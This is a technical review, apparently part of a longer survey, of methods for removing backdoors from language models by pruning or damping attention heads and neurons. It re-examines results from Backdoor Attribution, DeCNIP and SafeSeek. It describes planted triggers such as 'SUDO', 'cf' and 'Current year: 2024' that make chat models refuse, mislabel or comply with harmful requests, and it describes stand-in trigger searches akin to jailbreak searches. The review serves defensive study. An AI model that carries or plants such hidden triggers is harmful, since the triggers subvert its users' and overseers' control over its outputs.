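Yu, Zhou and colleagues (*Backdoor Attribution*, 2025) looked for individual attention heads responsible for backdoors in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, two chat models about twenty times the size of GPT-2 Medium. They fine-tuned three backdoors into each model. One changed the category the model gave to a news story, another made it refuse every request with a fixed sentence, and the third, a "jailbreak" backdoor, made it comply with harmful requests.

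Their score measures how far a head can push the model towards the attacker's output when the trigger is absent:

1. They run triggered inputs through the model and average each head's output at the last token. Call this average ā.
2. They run a clean input x and record the probability of the attacker's output y′.
3. They run x again with one head's output replaced by ā, and record the new probability.
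4. They subtract, after adjusting for the length of y′, and average the difference over many clean inputs.

For a single input the score is

P(y′ | x, head's output = ā)^(1/n) − P(y′ | x)^(1/n)

where n is the number of tokens in y′. Suppose y′ has two tokens and replacing the head's output raises its probability from 0.0004 to 0.0225. The square roots are 0.02 and 0.15, so the head scores 0.13. Yu and colleagues use probabilities because the model can compute them for a known output in one pass, whereas measuring the ASR would require it to write every answer token by token for every head.

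The defender needs triggered inputs to compute ā and the attacker's output to compute the probabilities. This is far more information than the customer in Fine-Pruning has.

A head with a high score can promote the backdoor but may not be necessary for it. In Llama-2 with the refusal backdoor, one head in layer 30 raised the probability of the attacker's sentence by about 20 percentage points per token. Yet the attack success rate was still 99% after Yu and colleagues ablated the eight highest-scoring heads. Perhaps a head so close to the output only helps produce a sentence that earlier components have already determined. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes this problem in a backdoor that switches the model to French. Features in late layers could score highly because they help produce French text, even when intervening on them did not control the backdoor.

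### Which backdoors head ablation removes

Yu and colleagues tested whether the heads were necessary by setting the outputs of the highest-scoring ones to zero while the model processed triggered inputs. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent. Thirty-two heads are about 3% of the total.

| Model and backdoor | 0 heads | 4 heads | 8 heads | 16 heads | 32 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
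| Llama-2, news category | 100 | 98.4 | 95.2 | 29.0 | 9.7 |
| Llama-2, fixed refusal | 100 | 100 | 99.2 | 98.4 | 69.5 |
| Llama-2, jailbreak | 75.8 | 39.8 | 11.7 | 7.8 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5, news category | 91.9 | 90.3 | 85.5 | 59.7 | 30.6 |
| Qwen2.5, fixed refusal | 100 | 88.3 | 87.5 | 82.4 | 90.6 |
| Qwen2.5, jailbreak | 78.9 | 73.4 | 77.3 | 66.8 | 54.3 |

The abstract reports that ablating about 3% of heads reduces the attack success rate by over 90%. That is true of two of the six backdoors, both in Llama-2. In Qwen2.5, the largest reduction was 67%, and the refusal backdoor became stronger again as the number of ablated heads rose from 16 to 32. Yu, Zhou and colleagues repeat the 90% figure in the abstract of *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, a later version of the paper for the machine-learning conference ICML.

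The type of backdoor matters, but the experiment cannot show why, because the three backdoors differ in both trigger and behaviour. The triggers are sentences around the news story, a phrase at the start of the request ("Current year: 2024") and a single word at a random position ("SUDO"). Heads may also be the wrong place to look for some of these backdoors. Fine-tuning changed MLP weights as well as attention weights, and a method that scores only heads would miss any part of a backdoor in the MLPs. SafeSeek, the later method by Yu and colleagues that learns masks over neurons, is partly a response to this limitation.

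The three ASRs also have different flaws. For news stories, any answer other than the attacker's category lowers the ASR, even if that answer is wrong. All the news figures are multiples of 1/62, so the 9.7% probably means 6 stories out of 62. For the jailbreak backdoor, an answer counts as a successful attack unless it contains a phrase from a list of refusals. A model that produced gibberish would therefore have a high ASR, which makes the fall to 3.5% more convincing than the others, although a model that refused everything would also have a low ASR. For the refusal backdoor, only the attacker's exact sentence counts as a success.

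Yu and colleagues did not ablate random heads for comparison, which is odd because they used random heads to test another technique, described below. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares the effect of its five strongest heads with 1,000 random draws, and also warns of a programming error that is easy to make. A shared matrix mixes the outputs of the heads in a layer, so zeroing numbers after this matrix removes a little of every head's output. On a copying task, effects measured this way had almost no correlation (0.06) with correctly measured effects, and the two lists of the five most important heads had none in common. Yu and colleagues' formula avoids the error because it subtracts only the chosen head's contribution.

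### Refusals in other words

*Backdoor Attribution* does not report clean performance after the ablation. An independent reproduction published on the forum LessWrong, *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, reports it for the refusal backdoor. Its author repeated the ablations on both models, using 256 requests the models had not seen in fine-tuning, and obtained similar ASRs. With 32 heads ablated, the ASR was 65% in Llama-2 and 74% in Qwen2.5.

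The author then had another language model classify the answers as good, strange, wrong or refused, and checked 280 of its classifications by hand. Llama-2 still refused about 99% of triggered requests. In 58 of the 256 answers, it had only reworded the refusal to some variation of "We are sorry", which the original ASR counts as a removed backdoor. Ablation therefore reduced the ASR by about a third without making the model noticeably more helpful.

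After ablation, Qwen2.5 gave more good answers to triggered requests, but also more wrong ones. On requests without the trigger, it gave fewer good answers and began to refuse harmless requests. This decline started with two ablated heads, but the attack success rate did not fall until four were ablated. Llama-2 also got worse on ordinary requests, so the reproduction found no number of heads that could be ablated to weaken the backdoor without harming the model.

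These results cover one backdoor in two older models, and fine-tuning had already made the models' ordinary answers worse. The experiments used zero ablation, and the author suggests trying mean ablation, which might do less damage.

Yu and colleagues had more success with a method that is no longer pruning, since it leaves the heads in place. They added up the average triggered outputs ā of the 32 highest-scoring heads and subtracted the sum from the residual stream at one layer. For the refusal backdoor, the ASR fell to 4.7% in Llama-2 and 25% in Qwen2.5. Sums from randomly chosen heads had little effect. The improvement was again partly due to refusals being worded differently. In the reproduction, the ASR in Llama-2 was lowest when the sum was subtracted at layer 20, but 69.5% of the answers there were "Sorry. I can not help with that."

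Subtracting the signal at layer 11 produced about ten times as many good answers as subtracting it at layer 20, so tuning the method by attack success rate would lead to the wrong layer. Even at the best layer, Llama-2 answered only 30% of triggered requests well, compared with 66% of requests without the trigger. For Qwen2.5, the figures were 21% and 74%.

### One head at a time in *Backdoor Collapse*

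*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found much larger effects from single heads. They also used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a "Current year" trigger, but made a head's attention uniform instead of setting its output to zero. The head still passes information along, but it gives every available token the same weight, so it can no longer single out the trigger.

Lin and colleagues found that disabling one attention head in layer 18, the layer most important to the original backdoor, reduced the attack success rate (ASR) by 40% on average. They then planted two more backdoors in the same model, as part of a defence that later removes all the backdoors together through further training. After this, the most important layer was layer 4, and disabling one head there reduced the original trigger's ASR by 94% on average.

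By contrast, ablating the highest-scoring head in Yu and colleagues' version of Qwen2.5 left the ASR of the refusal backdoor at 100%. The results may differ partly because the backdoor in Lin and colleagues' main example only adds "Aha" to the start of an answer. But Lin and colleagues' results are also suspiciously uniform. Across the heads of the key layer, the reduction for the original trigger ranged only from 39.8% to 43.2%. If a few heads detected the trigger, disabling the others should have done very little.

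Uniform attention may disturb the whole layer by mixing irrelevant tokens into the residual stream. Qwen2.5 also shares parameters among several attention heads, so an ablation that changes the shared parameters could disable more than the head being tested. The large drops are therefore weak evidence that any particular head carries the backdoor. They also do not measure how well the model still answers ordinary requests.

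### Six ways to prune heads without the trigger

In *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2025) gave the defender much less information. She has downloaded a BERT model that may contain a backdoor. She has clean film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, but no triggered inputs and no clean copy of the model. She fine-tunes the model on about 60,000 clean sentences, scores its attention heads and prunes them in steps until accuracy on a validation set falls below 85%. She then removes the same heads from the original download and fine-tunes the result.

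The six strategies differ in how they choose heads:

- Gradient-based pruning removes heads whose weights have the smallest gradients on clean data.
- A variant adds penalties on the size of the weights during fine-tuning.
- Layer-wise pruning removes the heads with the lowest variance, from 20% of heads in the early layers to 80% in the deepest.
- Randomised pruning removes heads at random several times and combines the resulting models.
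- Reinforcement-learning pruning usually takes the remaining head with the lowest variance and sometimes takes a random one.
- Bayesian pruning switches off random parts of the model repeatedly and removes the heads with the least uncertainty.

Chapagain and colleagues tested two triggers that a search for strange words would miss. The syntactic trigger is a sentence structure, a subordinate clause followed by a comma and the main clause. The stylistic trigger is the style of poetry or the Bible. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR), which is the percentage of negative sentences that the model classifies as positive, with clean accuracy in brackets. PURE is an earlier method that prunes heads by variance and normalises attention.

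| Method | Syntactic trigger | Stylistic trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning alone | 41.7 (91.9) | 35.4 (92.3) |
| Fine-tuning at a higher learning rate | 33.4 (91.5) | 28.2 (91.3) |
| PURE | 34.5 (91.6) | 29.5 (91.7) |
| Gradient-based | 31.7 (91.6) | 30.3 (91.3) |
| Gradient-based with penalties | 33.6 (92.7) | 31.6 (91.0) |
| Layer-wise | 37.4 (92.6) | 33.0 (92.5) |
| Randomised | 37.5 (92.4) | 32.3 (92.6) |
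| Reinforcement learning | 35.5 (92.7) | 28.1 (92.8) |
| Bayesian | 37.4 (92.6) | 29.5 (92.6) |

Gradient-based pruning did best on the syntactic trigger and reinforcement learning on the stylistic one, with Bayesian pruning close behind. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't use these results to choose a method. None of the methods removed either backdoor by the usual standard, though a clean model would probably also misclassify some negative sentences rewritten as poetry.

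Pruning added little to ordinary fine-tuning. Raising the learning rate came within 2 points of the best pruning strategy on the syntactic trigger and matched it on the stylistic one, though its results varied by almost 4 points between runs. On the stylistic trigger, the main benefit of pruning was 1.5 points higher accuracy with reinforcement learning. On the syntactic trigger, pruning by layer-wise or Bayesian scores did no better than randomised pruning, although combining several models may help the randomised method.

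### Why uninformative heads resemble dormant neurons

All of these strategies except random selection assume that a backdoor is located in heads that contribute little on clean data. Fine-Pruning makes the same assumption about neurons and differs only in how it measures inactivity.

The gradient score shows the connection most clearly. For each head, Chapagain and colleagues add up

‖∂L/∂W_key‖₂

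over batches of clean data, where L is the model's error and W_key holds the weights that help to decide which tokens the head attends to. Like the trigger weight in the Fine-Pruning example, a head that responds only to the trigger would have a gradient near zero on clean data, so gradient-based pruning would remove it early.

Variance measures dormancy slightly differently from the average activation used in Fine-Pruning. A head that outputs 5 on every clean input is active by its average but has no variance, so it would be removed under a variance score. Using variance suits transformers, where a head may have a steady output and still contribute no information about a particular sentence.

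All these scores fail when the backdoor uses a head that the model also needs for clean text. This is likely when the trigger is a sentence structure, since the model must understand subordinate clauses in clean sentences too. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* compares the heads that process a language-switching trigger with those that normally represent the output language. Of the heads in either group, between 18% and 43% were in both, depending on the model. A defender who scores heads on clean data would keep the shared heads, and a defender who knows the trigger and prunes them could damage the model's normal use of language.

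The gradient can also be small for a head that matters. If a head gives 99% of its attention to one token, small changes to its key weights barely change its attention. The sensitivity of an attention weight p to its own score is p(1 − p), which is about 0.01 at p = 0.99 and 0.25 at p = 0.5. A head that consistently attends to the right token could therefore look less important than one that splits its attention between tokens.

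Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, nearly reverse the rule. They treat a head as suspicious if its gradient is *large* and its attention pattern closely resembles another head's, because they found that many heads in a backdoored Llama-2 attend to the same tokens when the trigger appears. They can look for this similarity because they compute the scores on users' inputs, some of which may contain the trigger. The defender therefore does not need to know the trigger, but has to wait until someone uses it.

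## Pruning neurons in chat models without knowing the trigger: DeCNIP

Scores for attention heads leave out the MLPs, which hold most of a chat model's weights. A defender could prune dormant MLP neurons, as Fine-Pruning does, but would first have to redefine "dormant", because neurons in most chat models rarely output exactly zero. DeCNIP, a method published in July 2026, instead identifies neurons that respond to a substitute for the unknown trigger.

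### Dormant neurons in transformers

Most of the image classifiers in earlier sections use ReLU, but many chat models use SiLU:

SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

SiLU gives −0.27 at z = −1 and −0.07 at z = −4, so a neuron's output gets close to zero for strongly negative inputs but doesn't reach it. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025) notes that models with SiLU or the similar GELU do not have strictly zero activations. By contrast, *BitSparse* (2026) measured zeros in about 93% of activations in Nemotron-H-8B, a language model that uses a squared ReLU.

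Average activation is also a poor guide in these models. Their MLPs usually multiply two numbers to get a neuron's output, h = SiLU(g) × u, and u can be positive or negative. A neuron that outputs 10 on half the clean inputs and −10 on the other half has an average of zero, though it is very active. *ReLU² Wins* (2024) therefore judges neurons in LLaMA-2 by the size of their contribution to the layer's output. For neuron j this is

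|h_j| × ‖w_j‖

where w_j holds the weights that carry the neuron's output into the residual stream.

Many neurons are nearly inactive by this standard, so low activity on a given text is far too common to single out a backdoor. *Configurable Foundation Models* (2024) reports almost no loss of performance after masking the 70% of neurons with the lowest activations, or the 80% with the smallest contributions. The inactive neurons change with the input, so this result doesn't mean that a defender could permanently delete 70% of a model's neurons.

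Researchers who tried dormant-neuron pruning on transformers had little success:

- In *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021), most triggers kept their full effect until 30% of the neurons were gone, while clean accuracy was already falling.
- In *SynGhost* (2024), the backdoor still worked until the defender had pruned 35% of the neurons on one task and 45% on another. At 50%, the model was no longer acceptable on its ordinary tasks.
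- In *Fine-mixing* (2022), Fine-Pruning weakened backdoors in fine-tuned language models at a reserve ratio below 0.2, which means keeping less than a fifth of the model.
- In *DF-LoGiT* (2026), Fine-Pruning reached its accuracy limit on an image transformer after removing only 3.5% of the MLP neurons. The backdoor survived because its neurons were active on clean images.

Three of these four papers propose attacks, so their authors stood to benefit if the defence failed. The *DF-LoGiT* backdoor is also a special case, because the attacker builds it into the weights as an explicit logic gate.

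### How DeCNIP chooses neurons

In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors that make a chat model comply with harmful requests. They compared the activations of backdoored models on harmless requests, harmful requests, and harmful requests with the trigger. In the first layer, the trigger made little difference. By the middle layers, the activations for triggered requests had moved away from those for other harmful requests and towards those for harmless ones, as if the model no longer classified the triggered requests as harmful.

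DeCNIP uses this pattern to search automatically for a stand-in trigger, a short string that makes the model respond to harmful requests much as it responds to harmless ones. The defender then compares activations with and without this string and scales down the weights of the neurons that change most.

The defender needs the model's weights, 50 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones, but not the trigger or the training data. She must also assume that the backdoor makes the model comply with harmful requests. The search does not target backdoors that insert insecure code or make the model refuse.

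The experiments also used the real trigger's attack success rate (ASR). The search accepted a stand-in only if its ASR was at least 90% of the real trigger's, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't calculate that threshold.

DeCNIP marks a neuron as over-activated if both averages below are positive and

A_trig − A_normal > η and (A_trig − A_normal) / A_normal > λ

It marks a neuron as sign-flipping if

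A_trig × A_normal < 0 and |A_trig − A_normal| > η

Here A_trig is the neuron's average activation on harmful requests with the stand-in trigger. A_normal is the midpoint between its average on harmless requests and its average on harmful requests without the stand-in. The thresholds η and λ are the smallest absolute and relative changes that count. Li and colleagues chose them separately for each model to keep the share of marked neurons within a reasonable range.

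A "neuron" here is one output of any of the three weight matrices in an MLP. In the gate matrix, which feeds the SiLU, DeCNIP marks neurons only for over-activation. The defender multiplies the weights of each marked neuron by a damping factor α, so DeCNIP strictly prunes neurons only when α = 0. The paper lists α as 0.01 in its settings, but its main results match the runs with α = 0.1.

The following invented neurons show what the rules pick out with the Llama-2 settings, η = 1 and λ = 0.25.

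| Neuron | Harmless requests | Harmful requests | A_normal | A_trig | Marked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to the stand-in | 2 | 4 | 3 | 6 | Yes, over-activated |
| Changes sign | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.4 | 0.9 | Yes, sign-flipping |
| Detects harmful requests | 0.5 | 5.5 | 3 | 0.5 | No |
| Detects harmless requests | 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 | Yes, over-activated |

DeCNIP misses the neuron that detects harmful requests, even though the stand-in silences it, because the rules don't count a drop that stays above zero. It marks the neuron that detects harmless requests, even though this neuron behaves normally. This is a weakness of using a midpoint as the baseline, and it matters because the search is designed to find strings that make harmful requests seem harmless. Damping a neuron that detects harmless requests could make the model refuse more often, with or without a trigger.

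### Results against seven rivals

Li and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9B-It, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They also tested Llama-2-70B-Chat to see how the method works at a larger scale. They planted four backdoors in each model, which they call BadEdit, VPI, SleeperAgent and JailbreakEdit. VPI and SleeperAgent use poisoned training, while JailbreakEdit edits the weights directly. BadEdit also edits the weights, but some results tables label this backdoor "Badnet", the name of a poisoning attack, so it is unclear which one they used.

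The DeCNIP paper measured the attack success rate on about 700 harmful requests that DeCNIP had not used. An attack counted as successful only if one classifier rated the answer unsafe and another confirmed that it followed the harmful instruction.

The rival defences work in different ways. Wanda, a compression method, deletes weights that contribute little to a layer's output. Quantisation stores the weights at lower precision. Safety fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of safe behaviour. CleanGen replaces suspicious tokens as the model generates text, and CROW trains consecutive layers to have similar activations. PURE and "grad", the gradient-based method of Chapagain and colleagues, prune attention heads.

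The table gives averages over the five smaller models and four backdoors, recalculated from the individual results because a few published averages do not match them. MT-Bench rates conversations out of 10, HumanEval measures the share of programming problems solved on the first attempt, and the Alpaca score rates answers to 2,000 everyday requests.

| Defence | ASR | MT-Bench | HumanEval | Alpaca score |
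|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.2% | 7.6 | 52% | 70% |
| Wanda | 29.9% | 6.0 | 27% | 57% |
| Quantisation | 52.3% | 7.4 | 50% | 69% |
| Safety fine-tuning | 22.6% | 6.7 | 32% | 57% |
| CleanGen | 37.8% | 7.4 | 51% | 68% |
| CROW | 44.6% | 7.4 | 50% | 63% |
| PURE | 31.8% | 3.8 | 11% | 70% |
| grad | 31.1% | 3.8 | 16% | 70% |
| DeCNIP, stand-in triggers | 3.4% | 7.3 | 51% | 69% |

DeCNIP had by far the lowest ASR and kept about 95% of the MT-Bench score, 97% of the HumanEval score and nearly all of the Alpaca score. On the original triggers, reported separately, the ASR averaged 2.5%. This result matters more because the defender wants to remove the attacker's trigger, not her own substitute for it. But the paper does not make clear whether the neurons pruned for this result were identified using the substitute triggers or the original ones. If they were identified using the original triggers,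 the result does not show that a defender who doesn't know the trigger could do as well.

PURE and grad were at a disadvantage in the comparison because they were designed for text classifiers such as BERT, and Li and colleagues adapted them using harmful requests. Both methods halved the MT-Bench score, which suggests that the adaptation failed. PURE's Alpaca scores are also unreliable, because 12 of the 20 are identical to those for quantisation, probably through a copying error.

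Safety fine-tuning did better on some models than its average suggests. It left an ASR of 2.1% on Gemma, 1.2% on Qwen2.5 and 3.1% on Qwen3. The Gemma result was lower than DeCNIP's 4.4% with the stand-ins. But safety fine-tuning reduced Qwen2.5's HumanEval score from 75% to 0.4%, and more than half of attacks still worked on both smaller Llama models.

On Llama-2-70B, DeCNIP lowered the average ASR from 56.53% to 7.33%, a relative fall of 87%. The abstract's figure of "more than 95%" describes the average of the smaller models and is slightly too high for the stand-in triggers, where the recalculated fall is 94.9%. Among individual models, the fall exceeded 95% on Llama-3.1, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, but was 89% on Llama-2-7B and 85% on Gemma. Li and colleagues give no clean scores for the 70B model, so the defence's effect on clean performance at that size is unknown.

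### What 0.1% of neurons does

DeCNIP damped between 0.04% and 0.13% of neurons, depending on the model and backdoor. Llama-2-7B has roughly 836,000 neurons by this count, so 0.1% is about 800. The claim that so few are enough is accurate for damping, but these neurons also affect the model's other behavior. The next table shows the ASR, with the HumanEval score in brackets, for two models with the VPI backdoor at different damping factors.

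| Damping factor α | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (deletion) | 0.1% (0.5%) | 0.4% (0.9%) |
| 0.01 | 0.3% (4.5%) | 2.4% (1.3%) |
| 0.1 | 1.0% (47.9%) | 4.7% (79.3%) |
| 0.25 | 1.8% (48.5%) | 41.7% (79.5%) |
| 0.5 | 15.3% (48.8%) | 68.5% (80.2%) |
| 1 (no change) | 86.5% (48.9%) | 78.5% (81.0%) |

Deleting the marked neurons left both models almost unable to program and lowered their MT-Bench scores to 2.3 and 1.4. The low ASR at α = 0 is therefore partly due to general damage to the models. The damage also shows that the marked neurons served more than the backdoor. This may be partly because the absolute threshold η favours neurons with large activations, which are likely to matter for ordinary text too.

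On Qwen3, keeping a tenth of each marked neuron's weights (α = 0.1) preserved nearly all programming ability, while keeping a hundredth (α = 0.01) destroyed it. Li and colleagues attribute the collapse to over-pruning but do not explain why it is so abrupt. The range of useful settings is also narrow, because at α = 0.25 the backdoor still worked 42% of the time. A defender can use her stand-in triggers to look for that range, which the customer in Fine-Pruning cannot do.

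The paper omits two tests that would help interpret these results. Damping the same number of randomly chosen neurons with similarly large activations would show whether the choice of neurons matters. Training the model further would show whether the backdoor returns, which seems possible because every damped neuron keeps a tenth of its original weights.

The contribution of each weight matrix varied between models. When Li and colleagues left the MLP's output matrix unchanged, the ASR for one backdoor rose from 0.4% to 11.1% on Llama-3.1 but only from 0.13% to 0.42% on Gemma. Damping one output of this matrix weakens everything the MLP adds to one dimension of the residual stream, so it affects many ordinary MLP neurons.

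### A stand-in trigger or a general jailbreak

The stand-in triggers worked about as well as the originals. On Llama-2-7B, for instance, their average ASR was 80.3%, compared with 82.4% for the originals. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the search uncovers hidden triggers. But the strings had little or no connection in meaning to the real triggers. The search also adapts a technique for finding strings that jailbreak ordinary chat models, so it might find such strings even in a model without a backdoor.

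Running the same search on a clean twin would test this. If the strings found there worked much less well, the backdoor would probably be responsible for the difference. Li and colleagues report no such control. On Gemma, one stand-in for the SleeperAgent trigger had an ASR of 57%, compared with 37% for the real trigger. They interpret the stand-in as a more effective way to activate the backdoor, but we would also expect this result from a general jailbreak unrelated to the backdoor.

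Comparisons with clean models have revealed this problem in a related setting. *CSO-LLM* (2026) scored candidate triggers for a backdoor that makes a model classify text as positive. The most extreme score was −0.999 in the backdoored model and −0.9967 in a clean one, so the score barely distinguished the two models. Words such as "beautifully" also scored highly in the backdoored model, presumably because they already suggest a positive review. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) similarly criticizes several earlier methods for reconstructing triggers because they were never shown to recover the real ones.

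In preliminary experiments, Li and colleagues found that fragments of the original triggers also worked, with ASRs of 30% to 70% on Llama-2, and concluded that a backdoor has many possible triggers. However, they do not report how often the backdoored models complied with harmful requests without the trigger. The harmful examples they used to plant these backdoors all contained the trigger. Without matching examples of the model refusing untriggered requests, such training may weaken its refusals in general.

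If the stand-in is a general jailbreak, DeCNIP could still be useful. It might weaken a mechanism that both jailbreaks and backdoors use to suppress refusals, which would explain why it also works against the original triggers. Or it might make the model refuse more often. The high Alpaca scores suggest that refusals did not rise much overall, since a model that rejected many everyday requests would score badly. But the model could still refuse more harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer. Li and colleagues do not test such requests.

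Removing a backdoor can also make a model less safe. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026), which gave the defender the real trigger, found that the residual-stream directions associated with backdoors overlap with those associated with refusal. In one Gemma model, removing only the backdoor direction raised the share of harmful answers by 14 percentage points. Protecting the refusal directions reduced the rise to about 6 points. DeCNIP has no such protection, so its effect on untriggered requests, both harmful and harmless, needs to be measured directly.

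### Dormant-neuron pruning against targeted pruning

No study appears to compare dormant-neuron pruning with targeted pruning on the same language model and with the same limit on lost clean performance. The DeCNIP results come closest, if Wanda counts as dormant-neuron pruning because it tends to delete weights whose inputs are weak on ordinary text. DeCNIP did much better than Wanda on both ASR and clean performance. But Wanda removes individual weights to compress a model, and Li and colleagues did not adjust the two methods to lose the same amount of clean performance.

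*ToxScreen* compares more ways of pruning backdoored chat models, at 10%, 50% and 90% removal. It removes whole attention heads, whole MLP layers, the smallest weights or random weights. Removing individual weights cut the ASR of a refusal-suppressing backdoor to about 2%, but MMLU fell to about 30%, not far above guessing. None of its five strategies selects neurons by their activity on clean inputs or their response to a trigger.

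*Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compares its defence with Fine-Pruning and other methods on language models. The defence merges the backdoored model with a clean one and adds information to the prompt, so the comparison cannot show which way of choosing neurons is better.

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* contains the closest direct test. It applies Fine-Pruning, Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) and Channel Lipschitz Pruning (CLP) to two models that describe images or answer questions about them. All three methods prune only the adapter, a small module that passes image features to the language model. The table gives ASRs averaged over six attacks and two tasks, calculated from the individual results.

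| Model | Fine-tuning alone | Fine-Pruning | ANP | CLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 89% | 37% | 53% | 41% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 34% | 48% | 99% | 98% |

Fine-Pruning worked better than both newer scores, the reverse of most results on image classifiers. On LLaVA, much of the improvement seems to come from pruning, since fine-tuning alone left an ASR of 89%. On Qwen3-VL, fine-tuning alone had the lowest ASR but sometimes ruined the model, in one case cutting its question-answering score from 84% to 9%.

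The comparison still gives Fine-Pruning an advantage, because the researchers chose its pruning ratio separately for each backdoor, within their 2.5% limit on lost clean performance, and then fine-tuned the adapter on 1,000 clean examples. ANP and CLP used fixed thresholds and no fine-tuning. On Qwen3-VL, ANP left the ASR almost unchanged in every test, so its threshold may have been too strict to remove much.

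A fair comparison would let each method prune until it had lost the same amount of clean performance, then fine-tune either every model or none. All the methods would also need to either delete neurons or damp them equally, because DeCNIP's results at α = 0 show that its advantage could depend on damping.

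## Learning which components to remove: SafeSeek

DeCNIP scores each neuron by a fixed rule. SafeSeek, which Yu and colleagues published in March 2026, instead gives every neuron an on-off switch and uses gradient descent to find settings that stop the backdoor but preserve the model's other behaviour.

Training uses 100 examples and pairs triggered prompts with the answers the model should have given, so the defender must know the real trigger. She must also know the attacker's output.

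### Training an on-off switch

Gradient descent works by making small changes, but a neuron is either removed or kept. SafeSeek therefore gives each neuron a score z, which can take any value, and converts it into a mask value in two steps:

m = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

m̂ = 1 if m > 0.5, and 0 otherwise

The sigmoid function in the first line turns the score into a number between 0 and 1, and the hard threshold in the second line rounds it to 0 or 1. The model multiplies the neuron's output by m̂, so every neuron is fully on or off during training, as it will be in the pruned model.

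Rounding has a drawback. A tiny change in z almost never changes m̂, so the true gradient is zero and the scores would never move. The straight-through estimator solves this by leaving the rounding out of the gradient calculation, as if m̂ were equal to m:

∂L/∂z ≈ ∂L/∂m̂ × m(1 − m)

Suppose a neuron starts at z = 0.2, the initial value in Yu and colleagues' settings. Then m is about 0.55 and m̂ is 1, so the neuron is on. If ∂L/∂m̂ is 2, lowering m̂ would reduce the loss, and the estimated gradient for z is 2 × 0.55 × 0.45 ≈ 0.5. With plain gradient descent and a learning rate of 0.01, each step lowers z by about 0.005. After about 40 steps, z falls below 0 and the neuron switches off. It can switch on again later because the estimator still gives z a gradient.

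The estimate can be wrong because it measures the effect of turning a neuron down slightly, not of switching it off. It also measures neurons one at a time, although removing two together may have a different effect from removing either alone.

### Two masks for one backdoor

SafeSeek trains two masks together on the same backdoored model. One leaves a cleaned model, and the other leaves a small circuit that should reproduce the backdoor by itself. The loss asks for different answers from each:

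| | Request without the trigger | Request with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned model | The normal answer | The normal answer |
| Backdoor circuit | Anything but the normal answer | The attacker's output |

A further part of the loss controls how many neurons each mask keeps. If c is a neuron's mask value in the cleaned model and b is its value in the circuit, the neuron adds

c·b + 0.5(1 − c) + 5b

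A neuron kept only in the cleaned model incurs no penalty, so this is the default. Removing it from the cleaned model adds a penalty of 0.5, so the mask does this only if the answers improve enough to outweigh the penalty. The penalty for putting a neuron in the circuit is much larger, at 5.5 if the cleaned model lacks the neuron and 6 if both keep it. Because these two values differ by only 0.5, training only weakly discourages overlap between the circuit and the cleaned model.

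Llama-3.1-8B has about 1.4 million neurons as SafeSeek defines them, so the two masks together have about 2.8 million scores. Training takes about 30 minutes on one high-end graphics processor.

### Three backdoors in two models

Yu and colleagues planted three backdoors in both Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B by fine-tuning each model on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them poisoned. The refusal backdoor made the model give a fixed refusal when a request began with a nonsense phrase. The jailbreak backdoor made it comply with harmful requests when the letters "cf" were inserted at a random position. The mislabelling backdoor made it assign a news story to the wrong category when the story was rewritten as poetry.

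SafeSeek tested each backdoor on the dataset used to plant it (in domain) and on a different dataset with the same kind of trigger (out of domain). The table gives percentages before and after removal. ROUGE measures how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer, here on in-domain requests without the trigger.

| Model and backdoor | Neurons removed | ASR in domain | ASR out of domain | MMLU | Clean ROUGE |
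|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, refusal | 0.42 | 100 → 0 | 100 → 0.4 | 68.8 → 67.2 | 80.2 → 72.1 |
| Llama, jailbreak | 0.13 | 90.6 → 5.5 | 96.1 → 5.5 | 69.4 → 67.9 | 100 → 94.7 |
| Llama, mislabelling | 0.14 | 100 → 15.2 | 100 → 30.1 | 69.7 → 66.4 | 100 → 100 |
| Qwen3, refusal | 0.18 | 98.8 → 1.2 | 99.6 → 5.5 | 75.5 → 75.7 | 89.9 → 86.5 |
| Qwen3, jailbreak | 0.13 | 85.6 → 6.3 | 89.5 → 6.3 | 76.1 → 74.6 | 92.9 → 82.5 |
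| Qwen3, mislabelling | 0.08 | 100 → 10.9 | 100 → 6.6 | 77.2 → 76.3 | 99.8 → 100 |

SafeSeek worked best on the refusal backdoor in Llama. Removing about 5,800 neurons eliminated the backdoor almost completely, and the model seems to have gone back to answering triggered requests. ROUGE on those requests rose from 2.9% to 52.7%, close to the original Llama's 50.1%. This increase is better evidence of removal than a low ASR alone, since Llama-2's low ASR in *Backdoor Attribution* was partly due to reworded refusals.

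According to the abstract, the model kept over 99% of its general ability. This is true of the average over three tests, but the MMLU score fell by 1.6 points, to 97.7% of its original value. That drop is about four times the reported standard deviation, so it is probably real. The change on GSM8k, from 72.5% to 72.0%, is well within the noise.

Clean ROUGE fell further, by 8 points, but the answers did not necessarily get worse. The original Llama scored only 30.8%, so a high score may mainly show that a model has learned the wording of the fine-tuning answers. ROUGE hardly changed on out-of-domain requests without the trigger.

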